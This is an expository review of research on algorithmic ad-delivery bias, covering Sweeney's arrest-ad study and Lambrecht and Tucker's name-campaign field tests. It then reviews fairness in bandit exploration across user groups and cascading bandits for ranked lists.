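Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name. A search for "Latanya Farrell" brought up an ad implying an arrest, but when Sweeney paid to see the records, she found no arrest. An employer who looks up a job applicant may see such an ad and never check the records.

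Sweeney did not determine the cause. Google let advertisers supply several texts for the same search, weighted them equally at first, and then showed a text more often if it got more clicks. Instant Checkmate could have supplied more arrest texts for Black names, or searchers could have clicked on those texts more often beside Black names, leading Google's algorithm to show them more often. Instant Checkmate's founders told Sweeney that they had assigned texts to groups of last names, not first names. Both Google and Instant Checkmate denied racial profiling, according to Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement*.

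On google.com, the company's ads also appeared much more often beside Black names. Sweeney's counts work out to about 44 ads per 100 Black names and 5 per 100 white names.

### One ad in 865 campaigns

Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, propose that a poor ad would stay up longer for Black names even if nobody were prejudiced. Google needs a certain number of impressions to find out that people ignore an ad, and these accumulate more slowly for individual Black names because they are rarer than individual white names.

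They tested this in 2019 by becoming advertisers. They combined Sweeney's first names with 14 common surnames, dropped three combinations that belong to well-known people, and set up a separate campaign for each of the remaining 865 names. Every campaign had the same ad for federal government jobs, the same landing page and a maximum bid of $10 per click. After six weeks, they downloaded Google's statistics.

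| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Average past searches per name per month | 4,618 | 13,011 |
| Average impressions in six weeks | 13 | 88 |
| Campaigns with a reported quality score | 74% | 95% |
| Final status: eligible to be shown | 22% | 11% |
| Final status: low quality score | 39% | 54% |
| Final status: bid not high enough | 39% | 35% |

The quality score is Google's rating of an ad from 1 to 10, based partly on its expected click rate. Every score Google reported for these campaigns was low, and 54.5% were the lowest possible. Lambrecht and Tucker conclude that Google had usually judged the ad's quality beside white names but more often had not yet done so beside Black names, so the ad remained eligible to appear beside Black names.

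A lack of clicks is much weaker evidence against an ad after 13 impressions than after 88. If searchers click on competing ads 5% of the time, an equally good ad has a 51% chance of getting no clicks in 13 impressions, but only about a 1% chance in 88.

### Search volume and price

If rarity causes the racial gap, the gap should be smaller among names that people search for equally often. Lambrecht and Tucker used regressions to estimate the gap while holding other factors constant. The table gives the gap in eligibility between Black and white names in percentage points, first for all 865 campaigns and then for the 741 whose ad appeared at least once.

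| Factors held constant | All campaigns | Campaigns with impressions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| Impressions | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Impressions and search volume | 4.6 (not significant) | 3.4 (not significant) |
| Impressions and price | 6.5 | 4.1 (not significant) |
| Impressions, search volume and price | 2.8 (not significant) | 1.7 (not significant) |

Search volume accounts for more than half of the gap. The 95% range for the remaining 4.6 points runs from about −1 to 10, so the data are compatible with no remaining difference or with one nearly as large as the original. Lambrecht and Tucker also compared names with similar search volumes. Among names with around 550 searches a month, Black names were 3.3 points more likely to be eligible, and among those with around 5,500 they were 5.7 points less likely. Neither difference was statistically significant, which fits the idea that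 the gap comes from the rarity of names rather than race itself.

The result for impressions fits less well. Google learns from impressions, not from past searches, so holding impressions constant should remove most of the gap, but it removed less than one point. Lambrecht and Tucker point to the many campaigns with no impressions, which skew the data, but impressions explain just as little of the gap when those campaigns are excluded. The reason may be that the regression treats a rise from 0 to 100 impressions as equivalent to a rise from 2,900 to 3,000, although an algorithm learns far more from the first hundred.

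The price, meaning Google's estimate of the bid an advertiser needs to reach the first page of results, averaged $12.15 for white names and $11.21 for Black names, both above the $10 limit. Price had a stronger effect in Lambrecht and Tucker's earlier study of ads for science and technology careers, *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), where fewer women than men saw the ad because younger women are more expensive to reach. They consider price a minor factor in the name test. This may understate its role, since holding price constant as well as impressions cuts the gap from 10.3 to 6.5 points. But Google's *About keyword status* attributes a failure to reach the first page to poor ad quality as well as low bids, so adjusting for price may also remove part of the effect of learning.

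The margins of error are probably too small as well. The published standard error of 2.5 points results from treating the 865 campaigns as independent, but they share 62 first names and 14 surnames. Anything unusual about searches for "Jermaine" can affect 14 campaigns at once.

### Campaigns that never appeared

The ad never appeared in 108 of the Black-name campaigns and 16 of the white-name ones. Lambrecht and Tucker include these campaigns in their main analysis because an eligible ad will enter the auction if somebody searches for the name. Without these campaigns, 18.8% of Black-name campaigns and 11.3% of white-name campaigns were still eligible, and the difference remains significant.

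The percentages correspond to 96 Black-name and 48 white-name campaigns that were eligible at the end of the test. Of these, 35 Black-name campaigns and one white-name campaign had received no impressions. So about 70% of the difference in eligible campaigns (34 of 48) came from campaigns in which Google had learned nothing from this ad, rather than learned slowly.

The statuses of the campaigns that did appear are also less different than the headline figures suggest:

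| Final status, campaigns with impressions | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 18.8% | 11.3% |
| Low quality score | 50.8% | 55.8% |
| Bid not high enough | 30.5% | 32.9% |

Google had rejected the ad for low quality almost as often beside Black names as beside white ones, and a five-point gap in samples of this size could easily be chance. According to Google's page on keyword status, an ad marked "bid not high enough" is also still active and can appear, but not on the first page. If these ads are counted along with those that could appear on the first page, about 49% of these Black-name campaigns and 44% of the white-name ones could still have shown the ad somewhere. Counting only the first-page ads is reasonable because the first page matters most to searchers, but the evidence that Google took longer to reject the ad beside Black names comes mainly from campaigns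 where the ad never ran.

The quality-score figures have the same weakness. Google reported a score for 74% of Black-name campaigns and 95% of white-name campaigns, nearly the same as the 75% and 96% in which the ad appeared at least once. Campaigns without a score averaged 0.1 impressions, so a missing score nearly always means the ad never appeared.

A missing score also doesn't prove that Google had no estimate of the ad's quality. Google's *About Quality Score for search campaigns* explains that a dash in place of the score means too few searches exactly matched the keyword. It describes the score as a diagnostic tool for advertisers that plays no part in the auction. Google began leaving scores blank in September 2016, well before the field test, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Quality Scores Reports To Show Null Values* (2016). Google's *About ad quality* states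 that an ad must reach a certain level of quality to appear. The auction therefore presumably uses some estimate of a new ad's quality from the start, perhaps based on similar ads, but advertisers cannot see it.

### Clicks on the ad

Lambrecht and Tucker reject the explanation that Google kept showing the ad beside Black names because searchers clicked on it more often there. They cite average click rates of 0.53% for Black-name campaigns and 0.56% for white-name campaigns. These averages give every campaign equal weight, so a name with two impressions counts as much as one with 3,000.

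In a footnote, Lambrecht and Tucker pool all impressions and find click rates of 1.1% for Black names and 0.7% for white names. They prefer the campaign averages because Google optimises each campaign separately. That is a fair argument about what the algorithm responds to, but the campaign averages are imprecise. The difference between them has a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point either way, which is more than half the average click rate. The pooled rate for Black names is also uncertain because it comes from only about 60 clicks, and a few names may account for many of them.

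The low quality scores count against the click explanation. If Google had found that the ad performed well beside some Black names, at least a few of those campaigns should have received a good score, but none did. The ad may still have been somewhat more popular beside Black names.

### Slow learning and miscalibration

Lambrecht and Tucker could see Google's reports but not its algorithm, so they don't know whether the algorithm uses an estimate of its uncertainty to guide exploration, how many impressions it needs, or whether it uses data about one name to make estimates for another.

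Their results are evidence of uneven learning speed, which can happen without any calibration error. Even a system with perfectly calibrated uncertainty would be less certain about an ad after 13 impressions than after 88. If it explores by favoring ads it is uncertain about, it may therefore keep showing the ad beside the rarer name.

A calibration error could make the problem worse. In the earlier worked example, a poor ad that started from a uniform prior needed about 96 impressions to fall behind the established ad. If Google started every name from such a prior, the average white-name campaign would have nearly reached that point after six weeks, while the average Black-name campaign would have been far from it. To check whether this happened, researchers would need Google's predicted click rate for each name and the uncertainty attached to it, neither of which can be recovered from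 a score from 1 to 10.

### The share exposed and the number exposed

Lambrecht and Tucker explain why learning speed matters with an example. An advertiser targets a group of 300 Black people and a group of 3,000 white people, and the algorithm needs 100 observations from each group to learn that the ad is undesirable. The shares exposed are

100 / 300 = 33% and 100 / 3,000 = 3%.

Lambrecht and Tucker point out that a Black person in this example is about ten times as likely as a white person to see the ad, even though the same number of people see it in each group. One could argue that the equal numbers show the algorithm treats the groups equally, but they cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman and others, who hold that fairness depends on the proportion of a group that an algorithm disadvantages.

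The number of people exposed measures the total harm, and the share of the group exposed measures the risk to each person. The choice of measure matters more when a platform tests many ads. After 30 such ads, each group has had 3,000 exposures, an average of ten bad ads per person in the smaller group and one per person in the larger group. If harm grows faster than the number of exposures, for example because repetition makes a false suggestion more believable, the smaller group also suffers more in total.

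Neither measure takes account of how harmful the ad is. An unpopular ad for government jobs does little damage however many people see it. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues that research on algorithmic bias should focus on how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both across and within groups. On that view the shares of 33% and 3% are a starting point, and the analysis also has to establish what each exposure costs. (The next section covers formal models of how this burden falls.)

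When people search by name, a bad ad may appear more often for one group's names than for another's, even if both groups are searched equally often. Suppose people make 3,000 searches for Black names, spread over 30 names with 100 searches each, and 3,000 searches for white names, spread over three names with 1,000 searches each. If the algorithm needs 100 observations of each name before it stops showing the bad ad, the ad appears in all 3,000 searches for Black names and in only 300 for white names. Lambrecht and Tucker note that Black Americans are less likely than white Americans to have common names, so this example is closer to the real situation than one that treats each group as a single unit. The harm in Sweeney's case also falls on the person whose name is searched, who may never see the ad.

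The field test did not measure the share of searches that showed the ad, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Over six weeks (about 1.4 months), the ad appeared in roughly 13 of 6,400 searches for the average Black name (0.2%) and 88 of 18,000 for the average white name (0.5%). This is the opposite of what the example with 300 and 3,000 people would lead us to expect. The estimate could be far off, because the search volumes are midpoints of wide ranges that Google reports and a few very common names have a large effect on the averages. Learning was also unfinished for many Black names, which could have accumulated more impressions later. Still, the fact that Black-name campaigns were more often eligible on the last day does not establish that the ad had appeared in a larger share of Black-name searches over the six weeks.

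### How much of Sweeney's finding this explains

In 2019, public-record companies still advertised more beside Black names. Lambrecht and Tucker used Google's data on which other advertisers appear in the same auctions, and found an average of 2.5 public-record companies per Black name and 2.0 per white name. On average, each company received 18.3% of the available impressions beside Black names and 10.3% beside white names. Slow learning could contribute to this pattern, but the companies could also have deliberately bid more for Black names, which Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge they cannot rule out.

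Their explanation works better for whether an ad appears than for how it is worded. About half of Instant Checkmate's 18 texts on Reuters mentioned arrest. If the company had supplied all of them for every name, and Google had learned little about rare names, the share of arrest ads beside Black names should have stayed near half. It was 60%, compared with 48% beside white names. Under those assumptions, the algorithm moved further from its starting point for the names it had less data on. The assumptions may be wrong, since nobody outside the two companies knows which texts Instant Checkmate submitted for which names. But slow learning alone doesn't obviously explain the gap in wording. More clicks on arrest ads beside Black names, or an uneven supply of texts across names, would explain it better.

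### Ads about religious discrimination

Lambrecht and Tucker ran a second field test with an ad that was meant to help the people who saw it. It offered information on employment discrimination and led to a government website about employment law. They targeted searches that combined the word "discrimination" with one of twelve religious terms, and allowed Google to include similar searches. After one day the results were as follows:

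| Search term after "discrimination" | Impressions | Clicks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 25 | 2 | eligible |
| Muslim | 20 | 0 | low quality score |
| Jewish | 18 | 1 | low quality score |
| Catholic | 2 | 0 | eligible |
| Atheist | 1 | 0 | eligible |
| Buddhist, Evangelical, Hindu, Mormon, Orthodox, Protestant | 0 each | 0 | eligible |
| Jehovah's Witness | 0 | 0 | low search volume |

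Google stopped showing the ad for two of the three terms that had more than a few impressions. Fast learning was a disadvantage because people looking for help with anti-Muslim or anti-Jewish discrimination no longer saw a useful ad. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that the relevant group size is the number of searches rather than believers. Protestants far outnumber Muslims in the United States, but the ad had no impressions for the Protestant term and 20 for the Muslim one.

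The rejections may also have been premature. The ad got one click in 18 impressions for the Jewish term (5.6%) and two in 25 for the Christian term (8%). If the true rate had been 8% for both, the Jewish campaign would have had a 57% chance of getting no more than one click, so these counts are too small to show a difference between the campaigns. Google may have had other grounds, since the quality score also covers the ad's relevance and landing page, and compares the ad with competitors in the same searches.

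The test is weak as a replication because it lasted one day and the comparison depends on two rejected campaigns. Most of the others stayed eligible with no impressions, which shows only that Google had no data on them. The twelve campaigns do show that Google can withdraw an ad after about 20 impressions. This makes a need for large amounts of data a less plausible explanation for why so many name campaigns were still eligible after six weeks, unless those names had hardly any impressions.

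The campaign for Jehovah's Witnesses fell under a different rule. Google's *Low search volume* explains that the system keeps a keyword out of the auction if very few people have searched for it in the past twelve months, regardless of the ad's quality. This rule may protect people with extremely rare names from a bad ad that a moderately rare name would attract, but it may also prevent people with very unusual legal problems from ever seeing an ad that could help them. Only one of the 865 name campaigns had low search volume status.

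### Proposed remedies and later studies

Lambrecht and Tucker advise advertisers to check whether the groups they target differ greatly in size, and to watch the platform's statistics for uneven delivery during a campaign. They ask platforms to reconsider whether the algorithm should need the same amount of data for every group before it makes a decision, especially for sensitive products such as health services, education and loans. They do not propose a particular algorithm.

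Lowering that requirement for small groups would show them fewer bad ads, but they would also lose more good ones. In the example with 300 people, cutting the number of observations from 100 to 30 would reduce the share exposed to a bad ad from 33% to 10%. But a good ad with a 3% click rate has a 40% chance of getting no clicks in 30 impressions, compared with 5% in 100.

They also suggest pooling what the algorithm learns from the same ad, or similar ads, across groups. In the name test, the average Black-name campaign had 13 impressions, but all the campaigns together had about 44,000, ample evidence that people rarely clicked on the ad. A system that combined them could have estimated the ad's click rate beside a new name almost immediately. Pooling works best when groups respond alike. If the pooled click rates of 1.1% and 0.7% reflect a real difference, a single estimate for everyone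 would undervalue the ad beside Black names. A later section covers pooled data as a source of priors.

No direct replication or detailed rebuttal of the two field tests seems to have appeared, and later field studies have examined other causes of uneven delivery. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (Sehgal and Svirsky, 2024) tested ads on Meta's platform in Brazil and the United States that showed models with lighter or darker skin. Advertisers had to spend $1,159 on ads with darker-skinned models to get the same engagement as $1,000 spent on ads with lighter-skinned models. When both kinds of ad shared a budget, Meta's optimisation tool put about 64% of the money into those with lighter-skinned models. A 16% difference in cost thus led to nearly 80% more spending on the ads with lighter-skinned models. This is close to one possibility Sweeney raised, that an algorithm correctly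 learns viewers' biases and acts on them, in which case faster learning would not help.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three core causes of uneven ad delivery: predicted relevance, competition between advertisers, and different rates of engagement. Learning speed is not one of them. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency whose Google search ads for small-business support had reached more men than women. They split the budget among campaigns that used Google's gender labels, while still including people whose gender Google had not inferred. This reduced the imbalance and cost less than targeting each group more narrowly.

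Dividing a budget this way could conflict with pooling. If an algorithm learns separately in every campaign, splitting one campaign into several leaves each with less data, and the algorithm takes longest to identify a bad ad for the smallest group. According to Google's page on ad quality, moving the same ads and keywords to another campaign does not affect their quality, which suggests that Google carries over at least some of what it has learned. Google does not say there whether it also applies what it learns about one name to another.

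## How the cost of exploration falls on different groups of users

A navigation app can learn how long a route takes only by sending drivers along it, and some of them arrive late so that later drivers get better directions. Recommenders and ad systems also have to choose which users to experiment on. So far, research on how this burden falls on different groups consists of proofs, simulations and calculations on existing data, not measurements of a live platform.

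### Experimenting on users

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised ethical questions about systems that automatically run experiments on people. They considered these questions urgent because such systems were emerging in infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. In a talk on the paper, they applied the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 US framework for research on people: respect for persons (protect users' autonomy), beneficence (minimise the risk to users) and justice (distribute the risk fairly).

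Microsoft Research's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016) noted very little debate about such experiments, even among scientists. More recently, *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that govern medical research. Mollen (2024) argues that uneven rules let research collaborations evade ethical requirements, and that the same requirements should apply across research practices.

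Companies have rerouted some drivers to benefit others. Google Research describes a live experiment in which a navigation app redirected a small fraction of trips to disperse traffic, which measurably improved driving speeds across the city. The experiment tested coordination, not a bandit, and it doesn't show which groups of drivers get worse routes when an app explores.

### Minority regret and the two bridges

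Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, turned the concern about driving directions into a mathematical model. They divide users into a majority and a minority, and define minority regret as the part of total regret that falls on the minority:

minority regret = sum, over minority users, of (best available expected reward − expected reward of the option chosen).

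They then compare an algorithm's minority regret when it serves only the minority with its minority regret when it serves both groups. If the regret is higher when it serves both, the majority's presence harms the minority. An option with given features has the same expected reward for both groups, so the same policy is best for everyone, and any harm comes from the learning process rather than from conflicting preferences.

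In their example, drivers must cross one of two bridges to reach the same destination. The majority group, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. In the minority group, the other 5% of drivers, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can choose either. Only the drivers in this last group, one in 400 overall, can suffer regret, because nobody else has a choice.

Suppose there are T = 1,000,000 drivers, and the reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. The model sets the gap between the two bridges' on-time rates at 1/√T, or 0.001, so the better bridge has a rate of 50% and the other 49.9%. LinUCB scores each bridge by its average reward plus a bonus of w/√n, where n is the number of trips over that bridge. The proof requires w to be at least 2√(ln T), about 7.4 here. The table shows the bonuses at the end of the run.

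| | Serving the minority alone | Serving everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Trips over the top bridge | 2,500 | 950,000 |
| Trips over the bottom bridge | 47,500 | 50,000 |
| Bonus for the top bridge | 0.149 | 0.008 |
| Bonus for the bottom bridge | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Bridge LinUCB picks for drivers with a choice | top | bottom |
| Minority regret if the top bridge is better | near 0 | about 2.5 |
| Minority regret if the bottom bridge is better | about 2.5 | near 0 |

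The bonuses differ by far more than the 0.001 gap in on-time rates, so LinUCB keeps choosing the bridge with fewer trips. The majority's trips give it more data on the top bridge, so it sends the minority drivers over the bottom one. This harms them if the top bridge is better and helps them if the bottom one is.

Raghavan and colleagues prove that in the harmful case minority regret grows in proportion to √T, but would stay below a fixed limit if LinUCB served only the minority. If the bottom bridge is better, the reverse is true. Miscalibration doesn't cause the harm in this example, because the linear model is exactly right and the confidence ranges almost certainly contain the true rates.

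A better algorithm cannot always avoid the problem either. Even after 50,000 trips over the bottom bridge, the margin of error for its on-time rate is about 0.4 percentage points, four times the gap between the bridges. An algorithm therefore behaves much the same whichever bridge is better, and is wrong in one of the two cases. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if both cases are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected minority regret of order √T. No algorithm can always match whichever performs better, LinUCB serving only the minority or LinUCB serving everyone.

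The amounts are small, however. With one driver in 400 affected and a gap of 1/√T, minority regret can't exceed 0.0025√T on average. That limit is 2.5 late arrivals among a million drivers and 25 among 100 million.

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) also objects that the example is "somewhat pathological" because the gap shrinks as the number of users grows. If the gap stays fixed, a UCB rule eventually identifies the better bridge, and in the long run the majority's presence can only help. But with a gap of 0.001, the difference in LinUCB's bonuses would exceed the gap for about a billion trips. The example shows that more data can leave a group worse off for a long time, but not that the loss is large.

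### When greedy choice spares everyone

Raghavan and colleagues also treat exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who would prefer the option that looks best now. A greedy algorithm removes this burden. It can get stuck on an inferior item, but they prove that it performs well when the data are varied enough, under these assumptions:

- expected rewards are linear in the features, with weights drawn from a bell-shaped prior;
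- the features on offer in each round are drawn independently from a fixed distribution;
- every feature of every option also varies by a small random amount, with standard deviation ρ;
- the algorithm updates in batches of at least a certain size, which grows in proportion to 1/ρ².

Under these conditions, the greedy algorithm's minority regret, averaged over the prior, is at most the batch size times the lowest regret any algorithm could achieve, plus a term that also grows as ρ shrinks. This bound holds whether the algorithm used for comparison serves the minority alone or everyone.

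This is because varied data can substitute for missing data. If an option's features are the average of two others', the system can simulate a reward for it by averaging their observed rewards and adding some noise. If the data vary enough in every direction, the greedy algorithm's log can be used to simulate the data an exploring algorithm would have collected.

The two-bridge example has no such variation, because each trip involves exactly one bridge. Many features in recommendation are also yes-or-no facts, such as whether an item is in a user's language, and don't vary by small random amounts. Even when features do vary, the guarantee weakens quickly as the variation shrinks, since 1/ρ² is 10,000 at ρ = 0.01. The result therefore doesn't justify a general policy of not exploring for small groups.

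### Why the lowest total regret burdens one group

Most research on fairness in bandits concerns fairness to the options being chosen. For example, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, balance how often a lender picks applicants from different groups. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) found comparatively little work on which users bear the burden of exploration. Baek and Farias address this question with their grouped bandit model, in which several groups share information but don't all have access to the same options.

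Their simplest example has two equally common groups, A and B, and three options with average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. Group A can use options 1 and 2, and group B can use options 1 and 3. Option 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but the system has to test it to learn that. They assume that the averages for options 2 and 3 are already known.

Each test of option 1 costs 0.5 if a member of A does it, because that person could have had option 2, and 0.7 if a member of B does it. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a classical result puts the number of tests needed in the long run at

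2 ln T / gap²,

where gap is the difference between option 1 and the group's best option. Over 3,000 rounds, ln T is about 8. Group A alone would need about 64 tests at a cost of 32, and group B alone about 33 tests at a cost of 23.

If the groups share data, 64 tests are enough for both, because A's comparison is harder. Total regret is 32 if A does all the tests and 45 if B does. The policy with the lowest total regret therefore gives every test to A. Sharing reduces B's regret to zero and leaves A's unchanged.

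An ordinary UCB rule produces this result even without information about groups. The upper bound for option 1 rises slowly between tests. When it passes 0.5, the rule tests the option on a member of A and the bound falls again, so it rarely reaches the 0.7 at which the rule would test the option on a member of B.

Baek and Farias prove that this holds generally for grouped bandits without user features. Whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone. The most disadvantaged group in this sense does the testing because giving it a bad option adds the least regret.

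### Dividing the tests by bargaining

They instead use a solution to bargaining problems that John Nash proposed in 1950. Each group's gain is the regret it would have had alone minus its regret when groups share data. The Nash solution maximises the product of these gains, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. The policy with the lowest total regret leaves at least one group with no gain, which makes the product zero, so this rule excludes it.

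In the example, if B does a share q of the 64 tests, A gains 32q and B gains about 23 − 45q. The product of the two gains is highest when q is about 26%. The table compares this split with other ways of dividing the tests. The figures use the long-run formula, which is only a rough guide at 3,000 rounds.

| Policy | Tests by A | Tests by B | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
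| Each group learns alone | 64 | 33 | 32.0 | 22.9 | 54.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 64 | 0 | 32.0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| Bargaining | 48 | 16 | 23.9 | 11.4 | 35.3 |
| Equal regret | 37 | 27 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 37.4 |

Nash proved that only his solution meets four conditions. No other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions get identical gains. Measuring one party's gains in different units doesn't change the outcome. Removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change it either.

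Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB, aims for this division without knowing the true rewards:

1. From current estimates, compute each group's target share of the tests of each bad option.
2. List the options that have the highest upper bound for at least one group.
3. When a user arrives, show an available option from the list if the user's group has not yet exceeded its target share of that option's tests.
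4. Otherwise, show the option with the best estimate.

In 500 simulations of the example over 3,000 rounds, group B almost never tested option 1 after about 200 rounds under the UCB rule. PF-UCB spread the tests over both groups and raised total regret by 4.7%, less than the 10% that the long-run formula predicts.

The loss from bargaining depends heavily on which groups share which options. In randomly generated problems where each group had a 50% chance of being able to use each option, bargaining typically lost 7% of the total gain from sharing when there were three groups, and 1.5% when there were 50. In problems where one group could use every option and each of the others could use only two, the typical loss was 33% with three groups and 52% with 50.

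Baek and Farias also applied the method to data on about 5,700 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin, whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. The system chooses a low, medium or high dose, and the reward is 1 if the choice is right. The table shows long-run regret, divided by ln T, for three racial groups labeled A, B and C in the data.

| Policy | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
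| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, sharing data removes nearly all of group B's regret but less than a tenth of group C's. Bargaining raises C's gain from 7.6 to 24.6 and increases total regret by only 1%. Most of the regret moves to group B. When Baek and Farias instead divided patients by age, the effect was weaker. The gain for patients under 70 rose from 13.1 to 15.4, while the total gain fell by about 6%.

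Baek and Farias calculated these results rather than running a trial. They fitted a linear model to the whole data set, assumed it was correct, and solved for each policy's long-run regret. The bargaining policy also raises an ethical problem because it uses race to decide who tests which dose, although race was not among the features used to predict the dose. Two patients with the same medical features could therefore get different doses because of their race.

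### Minimising the worst group's regret

Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, judge a policy by the regret of whichever group has the most. In their model, every group chooses an option in each round, and all groups see all the results. After some initial tests of every option, their algorithm, Col-UCB, repeats three steps:

1. For each group, find the options that could still be its best, given the current confidence ranges.
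2. Divide the testing of these options among the groups so that the least-tested one gets as many tests as possible, while no group's expected loss per round exceeds the current width of the ranges.
3. Let each group test its assigned options with the resulting probabilities, and otherwise use the option it currently rates best.

Their results show that sharing data helps when groups have options in common. If no two groups share an option, one group's data are useless to another, and worst-case regret is of order √(KT) for groups with K options each. If all G groups can use the same K options, each group does only a fraction of the tests, and worst-case regret falls to order √(KT/G), which is a tenth as much when there are 100 groups.

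Between these extremes, a group that could help by testing an option may have a much better option of its own, so it loses a lot with each test. Sharing may therefore bring little improvement in the worst case unless very many groups can use each option. If an average of N groups can use each option, and the same holds within every subset of options, the worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3)/N^(1/3) once N reaches about √T. With a million rounds, sharing starts to help at about 1,000 groups per option, and halving the regret takes 8,000. Sharing can help much more in a particular problem, because only options that are close to the best for some group need to be usable by many groups.

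Blanchard and Goyal prove that Col-UCB's worst-case regret over T rounds is within a factor of order (ln T)² of the best possible. For a million rounds, (ln T)² is about 190, so the theorem describes how regret grows rather than how large it will be. They ran no simulations and did not tune the algorithm's constants, which would require over 13,000 initial tests of every option in a million-round run.

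### Equal regret, least worst regret or bargaining

In the first example, the policy that minimises the worst group's regret also makes regret equal. The two rules differ when one group can't help another. Baek and Farias discuss a case in which group A's best option is option 1 and its only other option, option 2, is bad. Suppose the average rewards are 0.5 for option 1, 0 for option 2 and 0.7 for option 3. Group A has to test option 2 by itself, which gives it a regret of about 32. Group B incurs no regret learning about option 1, because A uses that option anyway. To make regret equal, the system would have to give B bad recommendations until B's regret also reached 32, which would help nobody. Minimising the worst regret doesn't require this. The bargaining rule can't rank the policies, because A can't gain under any of them and the product of the gains is always zero.

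A different change to the example exposes the weaknesses of the other two rules. Suppose option 1 is again the bad one, but A's alternative has an average of 0.2 and B's has 0.8. The long-run formula then gives these approximate regrets over 3,000 rounds:

| Policy | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Lowest total regret | 80 | 0 | 80 |
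| Bargaining | 77.5 | 10 | 87.5 |
| Least worst regret | 64 | 64 | 128 |

Minimising the worst regret more than triples B's regret compared with learning alone, and total regret is higher than if the groups had shared nothing. Bargaining never leaves a group worse off than it would be alone, but here it reduces A's regret by only 3%. Each group's gain is measured against how it would have done alone, so a group that would have done badly alone can still do badly. Baek and Farias acknowledge that other conditions would lead to other solutions, including compromises between bargaining and minimising the worst regret.

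When two groups have the same total regret, each member of the smaller group can bear far more of it, as with the groups of 300 and 3,000 people in Lambrecht and Tucker's discussion of search ads. Dividing each group's regret by its number of members would change which policy equalises regret or minimises the worst-off group's regret, but not the bargaining solution, which doesn't depend on the units used to measure each group's gains.

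All of these rules address the fair distribution of risk, but they leave out the respect for autonomy that Bird and colleagues also ask for, because users don't choose whether to take part.

### What a platform would need to know

To apply any of these rules, the system must know each user's group. Platforms often lack this information. In Corpus and Koenecke's study of search ads, for example, Google had not inferred some people's gender. The choice of groups also affects what a fairness check can find. In the two-bridge example, all of the minority's regret falls on the 5% of its members who have a choice of bridge, so averaging over the whole minority makes their regret look twenty times smaller.

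The models also assume that preferences are stable and that the features capture any differences in taste. In Baek and Farias's three-option example, option 1 has the same average reward for members of A and B. If B actually liked option 1, A's tests would give the system a wrong estimate for B. Long-run results hold only after enough time, but the interests of Yahoo's news readers shifted within ten days.

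The rules rely on confidence ranges that are valid and no wider than necessary. If the ranges in the first example are twice as wide as they should be, a UCB rule runs about 256 tests on group A instead of 64, because the number of tests needed grows with the square of the width. Group A's regret rises from 32 to 128, while group B's stays near zero.

Ranges that are too narrow can harm the same group even more. Suppose option 1 has a true average reward of 0.6, which makes it the best option for A but not for B. The first few tests happen to average 0.2, and an overconfident system puts the true average below 0.4 and stops testing the option. Group B loses nothing, because it has an option that averages 0.7. Group A gets 0.5 instead of 0.6 from then on, a loss of about 50,000 over a million rounds. A fairness rule based on the system's own estimates would record no continuing loss for A,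 because A is getting the option with the highest estimated reward for that group.

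## Unequal exposure of items in ranked lists

A bandit's choices also affect how much exposure each item gets, and sellers, musicians and writers may depend on that exposure for their income. Most recommenders show several items at once, so an item's exposure depends on its position in the list as well as on how often it appears.

### How a bandit learns from a list

*Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) presents a bandit based on the cascade model of how people read lists. In this model, a user looks at the items one by one from the top, clicks the first attractive one and ignores the rest. The system can therefore treat the items above the click as seen and rejected, but it learns nothing about those below. If there is no click, it counts the whole list as rejected. If each item attracts 10% of the users who look at it, about 66% of users reach the fifth item and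 about 14% reach the twentieth.

In this model, users keep reading until an item attracts them, so the order of the list changes only what the system learns, not the probability of a click. The model allows one click per list, and Kveton and colleagues acknowledge that models with several clicks explain real data better.

Their algorithm learns about each item separately. Zong, Sung and colleagues (2016), in *Cascading Bandits for Large-Scale Recommendation Problems*, point out that with 100,000 films and lists of ten, it would need 10,000 lists just to show every film once. Their linear cascading bandit instead predicts an item's appeal from its known features x and a weight vector θ shared by all items. Its UCB version computes estimates and scores as LinUCB does, and lists the items with the highest scores. It updates a matrix M, which corresponds to LinUCB's A, with the features of every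 item the user saw, and updates the vector b with the features of the clicked item only.

If a user clicks the third of five items, the update adds the first three to M, adds only the third to b, and ignores the last two. Because the two rejected items are added to M but not to b, they lower the estimates for similar items.

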